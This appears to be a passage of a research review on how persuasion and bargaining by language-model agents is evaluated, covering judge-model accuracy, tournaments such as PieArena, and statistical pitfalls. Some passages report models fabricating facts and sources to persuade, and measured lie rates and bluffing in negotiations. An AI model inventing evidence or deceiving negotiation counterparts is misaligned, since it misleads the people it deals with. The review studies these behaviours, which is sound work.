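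In the same study, the models wrote arguments under four different instructions, and the most persuasive ones came from the instructions that let them make up facts and sources. A judge careful enough to mark down unsupported claims would underrate those arguments. It would also underrate a seller that invents a rival buyer, if the real buyer believes the story.

#### Eight models and 3,016 pairs of replies

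*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, released in August 2026, uses records of people changing their minds outside a laboratory. The records come from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. When a reply changes the poster's view, the poster marks the reply with a delta symbol. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies. The two replies in each pair answered the same post, and only one had earned a delta.

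Eight models played the poster and decided whether each reply had changed their view. They agreed only slightly with the real posters, with kappas from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Half of the replies had earned a delta, so these kappas mean the models were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models agreed more with each other than with the posters.

Most of the models also gave consistent verdicts across runs with different random seeds. GPT-4o-mini had the most stable verdicts, with a kappa of 0.900 across three runs, but the lowest agreement with the posters.

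The study doesn't include a human baseline. The models knew nothing about a poster beyond the post, and another person with the same information might have done little better. The labels are also imperfect, because a poster might change their mind without awarding a delta, or award one only after further discussion. In both cases the first reply would count as a failure. The low kappas therefore show that these models don't reliably predict whether a particular person will be persuaded, but not that they judge arguments worse than people do.

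The wording of the question strongly affected how often models accepted a reply. The published error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of replies when it played the poster, and about 20% when it was asked to predict the poster's response as an outside observer. Its accuracy was almost the same in both roles, at 54% and 53%. All eight models were more sceptical as observers, the role evaluators normally give a judge. An evaluator who wants to compare messages should therefore ask which of two is more convincing, since a general tendency to accept or reject then matters less.

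#### What people and models responded to

The researchers also estimated how features of the posts and replies were associated with success. In the table below, an odds ratio above 1 means success was more likely when the feature was present or stronger, and a ratio below 1 means it was less likely.

| Feature | Real posters | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Reply includes a link | 1.16 | 1.11 |
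| Reply's wording differs from the post's | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Reply uses definite words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (no clear effect) |
| Reply uses "we" and "our" | 1.03 (no clear effect) | 0.90 |
| Reply has lists or bullet points | 1.06 (borderline) | 1.05 |
| Post uses "I" and "my" | 0.99 (no clear effect) | 1.16 |
| Longer post | 0.95 | 0.83 |

The results for people and models differ most clearly on new material. Replies whose wording differed more from the original post did better with people and worse with models. Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), who compiled the discussions, had already found in *Winning Arguments* that dissimilar wording was the best single predictor of success with people. They caution that none of these associations is necessarily causal. A reply may use different words because it raises a point the poster had not considered, and the new point may be what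 persuades.

Some of the other contrasts are weaker than they seem. The researchers describe the models as more responsive to formatting than people, but the odds ratios for lists are almost the same. The estimate for the models was statistically significant, while the estimate for people narrowly missed significance.

The paper also reports that purely emotional appeals succeeded with 42% of posters but only 24% of the time with models. About 60 replies (1%) were of this kind, so the 42% figure could easily be off by ten percentage points.

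If these patterns carry over to bargaining, a judge may overrate a seller that repeats the buyer's concerns and underrate one that brings up something new. The study can't test this because it didn't involve any selling.

### When the judge can see the reaction

Judges do much better when they can read how the listener responded. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) also used discussions from ChangeMyView, but its judge, DeepSeek-v3.2, read whole conversations. It scored each one from 1 to 9 on several measures, including the quality of the conversation and its effect on the poster's view.

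The effect score separated successful conversations from unsuccessful ones with an AUC of 96.0, which means that a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure about 96% of the time. The quality score had an AUC of 76.6. Guessing would give 50.

The 96.0 mainly shows that the judge can recognise a change of mind when the poster announces it. In a second test, the researchers removed the poster's last message and had a simulated poster write a new one. The judge's effect scores for these conversations predicted the real outcome with an AUC of only 66.9, or 60.5 when the simulated poster had no personal profile. These results depend on the simulated poster as well as the judge, so they don't isolate the judge's ability to predict. A simpler test would have the judge score the conversation with the last message removed and not replaced.

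A judge that sees a whole negotiation has the same advantage, because the transcript includes the result, such as "deal, $1.80". The scale that Liu and colleagues used for harmful persuasion also lets the outcome affect the score.

Han and colleagues also tested ten models as persuaders against simulated people, so the models' judged persuasiveness can be compared with how well they persuaded those people. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between the two, calculated from the published scores, is 0.88 in debates, about 0.84 in psychological counselling, and only 0.31 in everyday requests, such as asking for a lift to the airport.

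In those requests, Qwen3-8B had the lowest quality score of the ten models but the fourth-highest effect. DeepSeek-v3.2 had the third-highest quality score and the second-lowest effect. Of the three tasks, requests are the most like bargaining, because the persuader wants the other side to do something. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the same judge gave both scores. A shared judge would normally make the two scores more alike, so the low correlation is still a reason not to use conversation quality to predict compliance.

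### Ranking systems despite errors on single items

A judge that is often wrong about single messages can still rank agents correctly. Suppose seller A writes a better message than seller B in each of 100 situations, and a judge recognises the better message 58% of the time. If its errors are independent, there is about a 94% chance that most of its verdicts will favour seller A. But as with repeated runs, averaging can't remove a constant bias, such as a preference for seller B's style.

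*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) is an example in which averaging worked. King and Flanigan tested 12 coding systems that had to find out what a simulated user wanted before fixing a program. Human annotators and a judge model, Gemma 4 31B, rated the coherence and naturalness of each system's side of the dialogue from 1 to 3. On coherence, the judge had a kappa of 0.51 with the human ratings, but it ranked pairs of systems in the same order as people did 84.3% of the time. On naturalness, the figures were 0.70 and 100%.

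These accuracies cover only pairs of systems whose human ratings differed significantly. Twelve systems form 66 pairs, of which 51 qualified for coherence and 42 for naturalness. If the judge guessed on the other pairs, its accuracy over all 66 would be about 77% for coherence and 82% for naturalness. Leaving out close pairs is reasonable, since the human ratings don't establish which system is better, but developers often need to compare systems with similar ratings.

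Like the judge, the human raters scored naturalness, and the two sets of ratings agreed. However, King and Flanigan found no clear relationship between naturalness and the share of programs that a system fixed. GPT-5, for example, scored low on naturalness, partly because it often failed to end a dialogue properly, but it solved 58% of the problems with the best of the three agent designs.

The closest comparison for persuasion is *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026), which ran nine published tests on the same 15 models. In some tests, a judge rated the argument or the attempt to persuade. Others measured a simulated listener's opinion, its answer to a question, or how much money it gave away.

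Eight of the tests were reliable enough to analyse further, and their rankings had an average correlation of only 0.25. The average correlation was 0.14 between tests with the same kind of scorer and 0.28 between tests with different kinds. The opposite pattern would be expected if judges measured something different from listeners' reactions. Eight tests are too few to rule out a difference, but what the model had to do seemed to matter more than who scored it.

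The judge did fairly well by the usual standard. It agreed with human verdicts on which of two written arguments was better in 77% of cases, with a kappa of 0.62. Like the 72% match with majority votes that Bamberger and colleagues found, this figure shows that the judge tends to pick the same arguments as people, but not that it can predict whose mind an argument will change.

### Expert ratings of legal arguments

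In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) compared expert ratings with effects on decisions. They chose 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for each side. Other models, in 20 combinations of model and settings, decided each case after reading an argument from each side. An advocate counted as persuasive if its side won more often, so this part of the study measured actual persuasion, although only of models.

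Two law graduates separately read 180 pairs of arguments for the same side of a case and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, for a kappa of 0.116. The table shows how often each graduate chose each advocate's argument.

| Advocate | First graduate | Second graduate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.7% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o | 44.4% | 48.9% |
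| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3% | 47.8% |

Both graduates put GPT-5.1 first, and it was also the most persuasive to the models that decided the cases. GPT-4o was consistently the least persuasive to those models, but neither graduate put it last. Suttle and Lillis infer that the models respond to features that the graduates considered unimportant. That may be so, but each percentage comes from 90 comparisons and has a margin of error of about ten points, and the second graduate's scores for the bottom three advocates are nearly tied.

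Gemini 3 Pro tended to side with the advocate that made fewer separate points, while the Qwen models tended to side with the one that made more. A single rating for an argument may therefore never predict its effect on everyone, and an accurate rating would have to specify the listener.

The researchers also gave some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. These advocates beat otherwise identical ones without the summary in all eight comparisons, but with win rates of only 51% to 68%. Content therefore affected the decisions, though usually only slightly.

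### What carries over to bargaining

The distinction between the two levels of correlation is purely statistical, so it applies to bargaining as much as to advertising. The figures for judges' accuracy are harder to apply to bargaining. Most come from tests of opinion, and people lose nothing by changing an opinion. A buyer that raises its bid has to pay more, so it has good reason to resist persuasion, unlike ChangeMyView posters, who ask for counterarguments and publicly credit the ones that work.

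The right standard for a judge also depends on the agent's counterpart. The low agreement between models and ChangeMyView posters is a serious concern if the agent will bargain with people, but matters less if it will bargain with other models. A judge may predict another model's reactions better than a person's, since the models in that study agreed more with each other, although none of them had money at stake.

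Sadab and colleagues' game is closer to bargaining because the holder loses part of its balance whenever it concedes, although the money was imaginary. The requester appealed on behalf of one identifiable person in half of the games and a group in a crisis in the other half. Research on charity has often suggested that people give more to a single named person, although the findings are disputed.

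The instruction changed the messages considerably. Requesters named a particular person in 80% of their turns in the first condition and 44% in the second. But holders gave away 19.8% of their money in the first condition and 22.0% in the second. Any advantage for the single-person appeal was probably small, at most about $1.10 per game. A judge that rated the more personal appeals as more persuasive would have been wrong about their effect on these holders.

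Wording may still have had some effect. Seven measured features of the messages, including their length, urgency and explicit requests for money, explained a further 3.6% of the variation after the researchers had accounted for who was playing. This figure may overstate the effect of wording, because games in which the holder gives something tend to last longer and contain more requests, so some requests may be a result of the holder's generosity.

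Unlike in a price negotiation, the requester in this game has nothing to sell, so refusing is nearly always the best choice for a holder that follows its instructions, whereas a rice buyer who refuses every offer gets no rice. No judge rated the requesters' messages, so the experiment tests one kind of appeal but can't show whether ratings are accurate.

No published study appears to directly test whether a judge's ratings of individual utterances predict the concessions that follow. The merchant study recorded both ratings and prices but published only averages for each merchant.

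The fixed-offer test described earlier could provide the missing measurement. A judge would rate perhaps 20 versions of a message without seeing any replies, and the researcher would correlate the ratings with the average concession that followed each version.

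## Whether rankings hold across models, counterparts and tasks

Every price or agreement depends on at least two parties, so an agent's score is an average over the counterparts it met, the roles it played and the rules it bargained under. A change in any of these can alter how the same agents rank.

### How much depends on the pairing

The tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran among five models is well suited to measuring this. Each model sold to every model, including itself, and all 25 pairings covered the same 600 listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The tournament kept binding offers separate from messages.

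The table shows the average share of the surplus that each model earned on listings with a bargaining zone, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% |

The top two models keep the same ranks whether buying or selling, but the others don't. DeepSeek-V3 is third as a buyer and last as a seller. Gemini 2.5 Flash is clearly the worst buyer but sells about as well as GPT-4.1.

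Sellers do better partly because they post the first price, but their advantage varies by model. The seller took 51.5% of the surplus when DeepSeek-V3 bargained with itself and 67.7% when o3 bargained with itself. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the role by subtracting the same amount from every seller's share.

Giving each model separate scores as buyer and seller works much better. A simple way to predict a seller's share, not taken from the study, is to add the seller's average share to the average share that sellers get from that buyer, then subtract the average for all sellers. For o3 selling to Gemini 2.5 Flash, this gives 77.0 + 75.7 − 62.9 = 89.8%, and the actual share was 88.4%. The prediction is also within 1.5 points for o3 against itself, DeepSeek-V3 against itself, and o3 buying from DeepSeek-V3. In these four pairings at least, the split depended on how good each model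 was in its role, with little sign of effects specific to the pairing.

Bad deals followed a different pattern. On the 200 listings without a bargaining zone, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. Their averages over all five buyers were 2.3% and 1.9%, exactly a fifth of those figures, so neither model sold at a loss to any other buyer. Without o3 in the tournament, both sellers would have appeared to always respect their limits.

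The choice of listings also affects the measured gap between models. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash captured 17% of the surplus when its limit was in the lowest fifth and 30% when it was in the highest fifth, where bargaining zones are wider. o3's share stayed between 44% and 50%. The gap between the two would have looked smaller in a test with only expensive goods.

All five models also received the same bargaining advice in their prompts, such as to open aggressively, use precise numbers and make smaller and smaller concessions. The tournament therefore measures how well models bargain with that advice, and a model that needs the advice less might rank higher without it.

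### Ways to control for the pairing

The easiest remedy is to have every agent face the same counterpart. Differences between agents then can't come from some having easier counterparts, but the ranking may hold only for that counterpart. The rank correlation of 0.90 between the two versions of TERMS-Bench has this limitation.

A round robin, in which every agent meets every other, covers more kinds of opponent. It requires more negotiations, since 13 models form 156 pairings of different models when each model plays both roles. An agent's average still depends on which other agents take part, as the losing sales to o3 show.

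Swapping roles means each pair bargains over the same case twice, with the buyer becoming the seller the second time. Evaluators should also alternate who speaks first, because in many cases either role can open.

Shared random seeds remove another source of noise. A seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, so agents tested with the same seeds face the same items, price limits and types of counterpart. The evaluator can compare two agents scenario by scenario. If their surplus shares in the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, this paired comparison needs half as many negotiations as a comparison on separate scenarios. Seeds don't usually make the whole negotiation repeatable, because a commercial model may answer the same prompt differently each time.

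### PieArena

Zhu and colleagues ran PieArena as a round robin with swapped roles. They started with 326 models and screened out those that were unreliable or failed two basic tests. In one test, no deal was possible because the buyer wanted to redevelop a landmark house and the seller insisted that it stay residential. In the other, the model had to successfully negotiate a job offer with a copy of itself. After this screening and some later additions, the final set had 13 models. The selection partly explains their high agreement rates and respect for limits.

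The models negotiated three business-school cases, each lasting up to six rounds. In Twisted Tree, a homeowner and a contractor haggle over the price of clearing storm debris. In Top Talent, the two sides negotiate the seven terms of a job offer. In Z-lab, an inventor licenses a health compound to a firm for an upfront payment and a bonus if regulators approve it. The inventor is more optimistic about approval than the firm. Each model faced each of the 12 other models six times per role in every case, for a total of 432 negotiations per model.

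The researchers then repeated the tournament with a planning step before every message. Each model privately summarised the offers so far and the other side's apparent goals, then planned its next move.

#### The ranking model

For each negotiation between A and B, the researchers predict the difference between the two sides' shares of the pie:

expected difference = tanh(*η* / 2), where *η* = (skill of A − skill of B) ± first-speaker effect + role effect

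The first-speaker effect is added if A speaks first and subtracted if B does. The role effect is how much better A's role is than B's in the case being negotiated. The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. A fitting procedure finds the skills and effects that best match all the negotiations at once.

For example, GPT-5 has a skill of 0.27 in the debris case with the planning layer, and GPT-4.1 has −0.28. Without any advantage from role or speaking order, *η* is 0.55 and the expected difference is 0.27, so GPT-5 would take about 63% of the pie and GPT-4.1 about 37%.

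This method uses the size of each result as well as who did better. It doesn't depend on the order of the games, unlike Elo ratings, which change after each game.

The model gives every agent a single skill, though, and assumes that a role helps all of them equally. Results from Bergemann and colleagues suggest that this is too simple, since Gemini 2.5 Flash was much weaker as a buyer than as a seller relative to the same rivals. Having each agent play both roles makes the average fair, but a firm that needs a buying agent would want a ranking based on how agents perform as buyers.

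Comparing shares of completed deals also leaves out failed negotiations. In the two cases with several issues, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks just ahead of GPT-4.1, with 47.1% of the pie in completed deals to GPT-4.1's 46.2%. But Gemini closed only 80.6% of its negotiations, while GPT-4.1 closed 96.5%. If failed negotiations count as zero, GPT-4.1 leads by 45% to 38%.

The published skill values for models without the planning layer also appear to be about a hundred times too small for the formula. With these values, the formula gives GPT-5 a lead of a quarter of a percentage point over its opponents in the debris case, but its actual lead was 26 points. The small scale doesn't affect the order of the models, but any split predicted from these values would be nearly 50–50.

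#### How the ranking changes with the case

The table shows six of the 13 models without the planning layer. The shares cover completed deals only.

| Model | Rank, several issues | Share | Rank, price only | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 58.9% | 11 | 44.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 56.1% | 7 | 52.1% |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 55.7% | 1 | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 53.6% | 12 | 41.7% |
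| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 49.8% | 4 | 51.0% |
| o4-mini-high | 13 | 36.5% | 8 | 51.3% |

Across all 13 models, the two rankings correlate at only 0.26. Much of the disagreement comes from the two Claude models. Without them, the correlation is 0.65. Some of the rest is noise, since the models near the top of the multi-issue ranking have overlapping confidence intervals. But chance can't explain the difference between Claude Opus 4.5's two shares, because their intervals are far apart.

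The price-only ranking comes from a single case, about storm debris, which each model played 144 times. That gives a fairly precise estimate of how well each model haggles in that case. The researchers would need more cases, rather than more repetitions, to show whether the same order holds for houses or used cars.

The planning layer also changed the models' ranking. In the cases with several issues, Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 rose from 42.4% to 53.1% of the pie, and Grok 3 Mini from 44.8% to 53.0%. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 58.9% to 50.8%, which would put it eighth by share. Because all the models had the planning layer, Claude may have bargained as well as before but faced stronger opponents.

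Doing well against others is also different from creating value together. In the job-offer exercise that models played with copies of themselves, two Claude Opus 4.5 agents reached 80% of the largest possible total, while students reached 87%.

#### Lying and reputation

Judge models also scored the transcripts for lies and for the reputation each agent would earn. Across all three cases, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest lie rate, at 39.9%, and Grok 3 Mini the lowest, at 5.8%. The scores vary too much between negotiations to be simple proportions, so 39.9% is probably not the share of negotiations that contained a lie.

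Honesty rankings depended on the case as much as bargaining rankings did. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest lie rate of the 13 models when the negotiation covered several issues (47.9%) but the tenth highest when it covered only price (24.0%). The rate for o4-mini-high rose from 6.4% with several issues to 46.8% with only price. Zhu and colleagues suggest that haggling over a price encourages bluffing because the arguments concern costs, urgency and rival quotes that the other side can't check. This explanation fits most of the models but not Gemini 3 Pro.

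The researchers also looked at 3,270 multi-issue deals to see whether lying got an agent a larger share. Agents that lied more than their counterpart took a slightly larger share. A difference of 0.45 in lie rate, the gap between the most and least deceptive models, was associated with a share only about 1.4 percentage points higher. A reputation score 0.1 above the counterpart's was associated with a share 2.3 points lower. This may be because nicer agents concede more, or because the judge gave a lower score to whichever side seemed to have got the better deal. In the second case, the reputation score partly reflects the outcome of the negotiation.

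#### Models against students

In PieArena, business students negotiated with each other in 23 sessions and with GPT-5 in 144. Zhu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 matches or outperforms trained students.

The evidence that GPT-5 outperforms students comes from Main Street, a negotiation over the price of a small building. In a balanced set of 68 deals, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the pie. But GPT-5 was always the buyer, so the result could partly reflect an advantage for buyers in this case. Having students bargain with each other over the same building would have shown how large any such advantage is.

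Top Talent is a better test because students played both roles. They had just received coaching on this kind of negotiation, and GPT-5 had the planning layer. In 40 deals, the students took 53.8% of the pie on average, but this lead was not statistically significant. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate advantage for the students or a slight one for GPT-5.

### Language and prompt wording

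Most of these tests are in English. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had four older models play three types of game in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati, for 4,320 games in total. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers kept the rules and payoffs the same across languages and added an instruction to bargain only in the chosen language.

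In the ultimatum game, one agent proposes how to divide 100 units, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Agents reached agreement in 93.1% of games in English, 86.7% in Punjabi and 84.4% in Gujarati. First offers averaged 43 units in English and 38 in Punjabi. In a resource-exchange game, agents traded about 16 units in English and nearly 19 in the other languages, but their final payoffs were almost the same.

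On average, language made little difference to how buyers and sellers divided a surplus of 20. Sellers got 7.1 in English and 7.9 to 8.2 in the other languages, a difference that was not statistically significant. The choice of model mattered far more. In English, GPT-4o got at least 19.1 as a seller, while GPT-3.5 got less than 1. In Gujarati, GPT-4o got 13.3 to 16.5, depending on the buyer, and GPT-3.5 sold at a small loss. GPT-4o therefore outranked GPT-3.5 as a seller in both languages, but its earnings in one language were a poor estimate of its earnings in the other.

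Sinha and colleagues also reworded the language instruction without changing its meaning. In the Punjabi ultimatum game, the first player came out ahead in 70.8% of games under one wording and in 52% to 57% under the others. Under the original wording, switching from English to Punjabi changed this figure by only one percentage point. Agreement rates and first offers varied less across wordings.

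### Models and instructions

Anthropic has compared the effect of the model with that of the user's instructions in two experiments with real goods. In one, *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees in four parallel markets. In two of the markets, each person's agent ran on either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, chosen at random.

Anthropic compared sales of the same items and estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These are large effects given the median price of $12. The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated $2.45 difference between Haiku and Opus buyers. The rest of the gap may reflect which items each pair traded, since the averages don't adjust for the item.

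Some participants had told their agents to bargain hard. Their goods sold for about $6 more, but they had also asked for about $26 more. After accounting for asking prices, Anthropic found no significant effect of aggressive instructions. However, participants chose their own instructions and the experiment was small, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence about models, which were randomly assigned.

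*Project Swap*, the September 2026 experiment in which agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices, was more controlled. Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

The experiment also shows that an agent can get a poor result without bargaining poorly. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about what people wanted. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books matched its user's on 61% of pairs, while guessing would match 50%.

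The finding about instructions depends on which models and instructions are compared. Liang and Xu told agents how costly delay would be, and these patience settings explained most of the variation in the contracts. The settings changed the economic situation, while a request to "negotiate hard" changes only the style. Instructions would also have explained more of the variation if the models had been nearly identical.

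### Equal results from different behaviour

Two agents can get the same score for different reasons, so their scores may diverge when the counterpart changes. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* provides an example. Groups of three people traded coloured chips that each player valued differently. Groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents then played with the same starting chips and values.

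GPT-4o earned about as much as the people but traded differently. People tended to propose swapping similar numbers of chips, usually at a profit to themselves. The language models proposed trades that gained them little, sometimes offering as many as five chips for one, and were rarely refused. The Bayesian agents proposed aggressively, as described earlier, asking for more chips than they gave.

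Each group contained only one kind of player, so GPT-4o never faced a person or a Bayesian agent. Its generous offers did little harm among copies of itself, because another copy received what it gave away and was likely to be generous in return. The same offers could leave it much worse off against players that ask for more than they give. Equal averages in separate groups are therefore poor evidence that GPT-4o would do as well as people when negotiating against them. A mixed group would test this directly.

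### How many independent results a study has

Even within one setting, p-values may overstate the certainty of a ranking. Statistical tests usually assume that observations are independent, but messages from the same negotiation tend to resemble each other because they concern the same item and customer, and each one responds to what came before.

In the merchant study, for example, Kim and colleagues tested the differences in judged persuasiveness as if all 7,521 utterances were independent, but the utterances came from about 1,635 negotiations (five merchants with 327 items each), an average of 4.6 per negotiation. The smallest gap, between the distilled 8b merchant and the prompted 405b merchant, was 0.070 points, with an adjusted p-value of 0.04.

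The following calculation is not from the study. It applies the earlier formula for correlated judges to utterances, where *r* is the correlation between utterances in the same negotiation and *m* is the number of utterances in each:

effective sample = number of utterances / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

The published results don't include *r*. If it is 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 3.6 × 0.3 = 2.08, so the 7,521 utterances carry about as much information as 3,600 independent ones. Standard errors grow by a factor of √2.08, or 1.44. A p-value of 0.04 corresponds to a gap of 2.05 standard errors. With the larger standard errors, the gap shrinks to 1.42 and the p-value rises to about 0.15. The researchers' adjustment for multiple comparisons would raise it further.

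The result doesn't depend much on the assumed correlation, since even a correlation of 0.03 would push the p-value above 0.05. The merchants all sold the same items, so comparing them item by item might recover some precision. Without that analysis, the study doesn't establish that the judge rates the distilled 8b merchant above the prompted 405b.

The difference in agreement between the same two merchants is much more secure. Each negotiation counts once, so there is no clustering of messages to correct for. The rates were 90.8% and 81.0%, and the standard error of the difference is

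√(0.908 × 0.092 / 327 + 0.810 × 0.190 / 327) = 0.027

The 9.8-point gap therefore has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 15 points. The merchant with the higher persuasiveness score clearly closed fewer deals, but its lead in persuasiveness could be due to chance.

Similar problems affect other studies. The 216 people in the chip-trading experiment played two games each, but the researchers analysed them as 432 participants. Sinha and colleagues compared 360 ultimatum games per language, but those games came from only 12 pairings of four models. Zhu and colleagues allowed for repeated pairings when they tested whether lying helps, but they calculated their leaderboard's confidence intervals as if every negotiation were independent.

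### What a reproducible study must publish

The full set of transcripts is the most useful thing to publish, with binding offers marked separately from messages. Other researchers can then compute a different measure, try another judge or investigate a surprising score. The complete prompts should accompany the transcripts, including any bargaining advice and planning-layer text, since both can change the ranking.

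Researchers should give each agent's exact version and the date of the test, as they should for judges. They should describe the counterpart in the same detail and publish results for every pairing and role. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, an overall average would have hidden that two sellers lost money only when they faced o3.

If a study publishes its random seeds, or the items and price limits they generated, others can test a new agent on the same scenarios. Rerunning a commercial model may still produce different conversations, so the study should also state how many times it ran each scenario and how much the results varied.

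Failed negotiations are easily left out of the results, and omitting them can reverse a finding. In the buying and selling game, Sinha and colleagues planned 360 negotiations per language, but their agreement rates of 97.1% for English and 99.4% for Punjabi cover only 350 and 308 negotiations, respectively. If all the missing negotiations ended without a deal, the rates would be 94.4% for English and 85.0% for Punjabi, reversing their order. A study should therefore count every negotiation it started and distinguish between refusals, timeouts, software errors and badly formatted answers. Formatting errors can be common. In PieArena, Claude Opus 4.5 reached a deal in 93.5% of its negotiations, but only 68.3% of its final outputs were in the required format. A program that enforced the format more strictly might have recorded many of those deals as failures.

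Finally, researchers should state their unit of analysis, which depends on what they want to generalise about. The unit is the negotiation for a claim about one agent against one counterpart, and the counterpart for a claim about how the agent does against counterparts in general. For a claim about bargaining in general, the unit is the case, so thousands of messages from a single case count as one observation.
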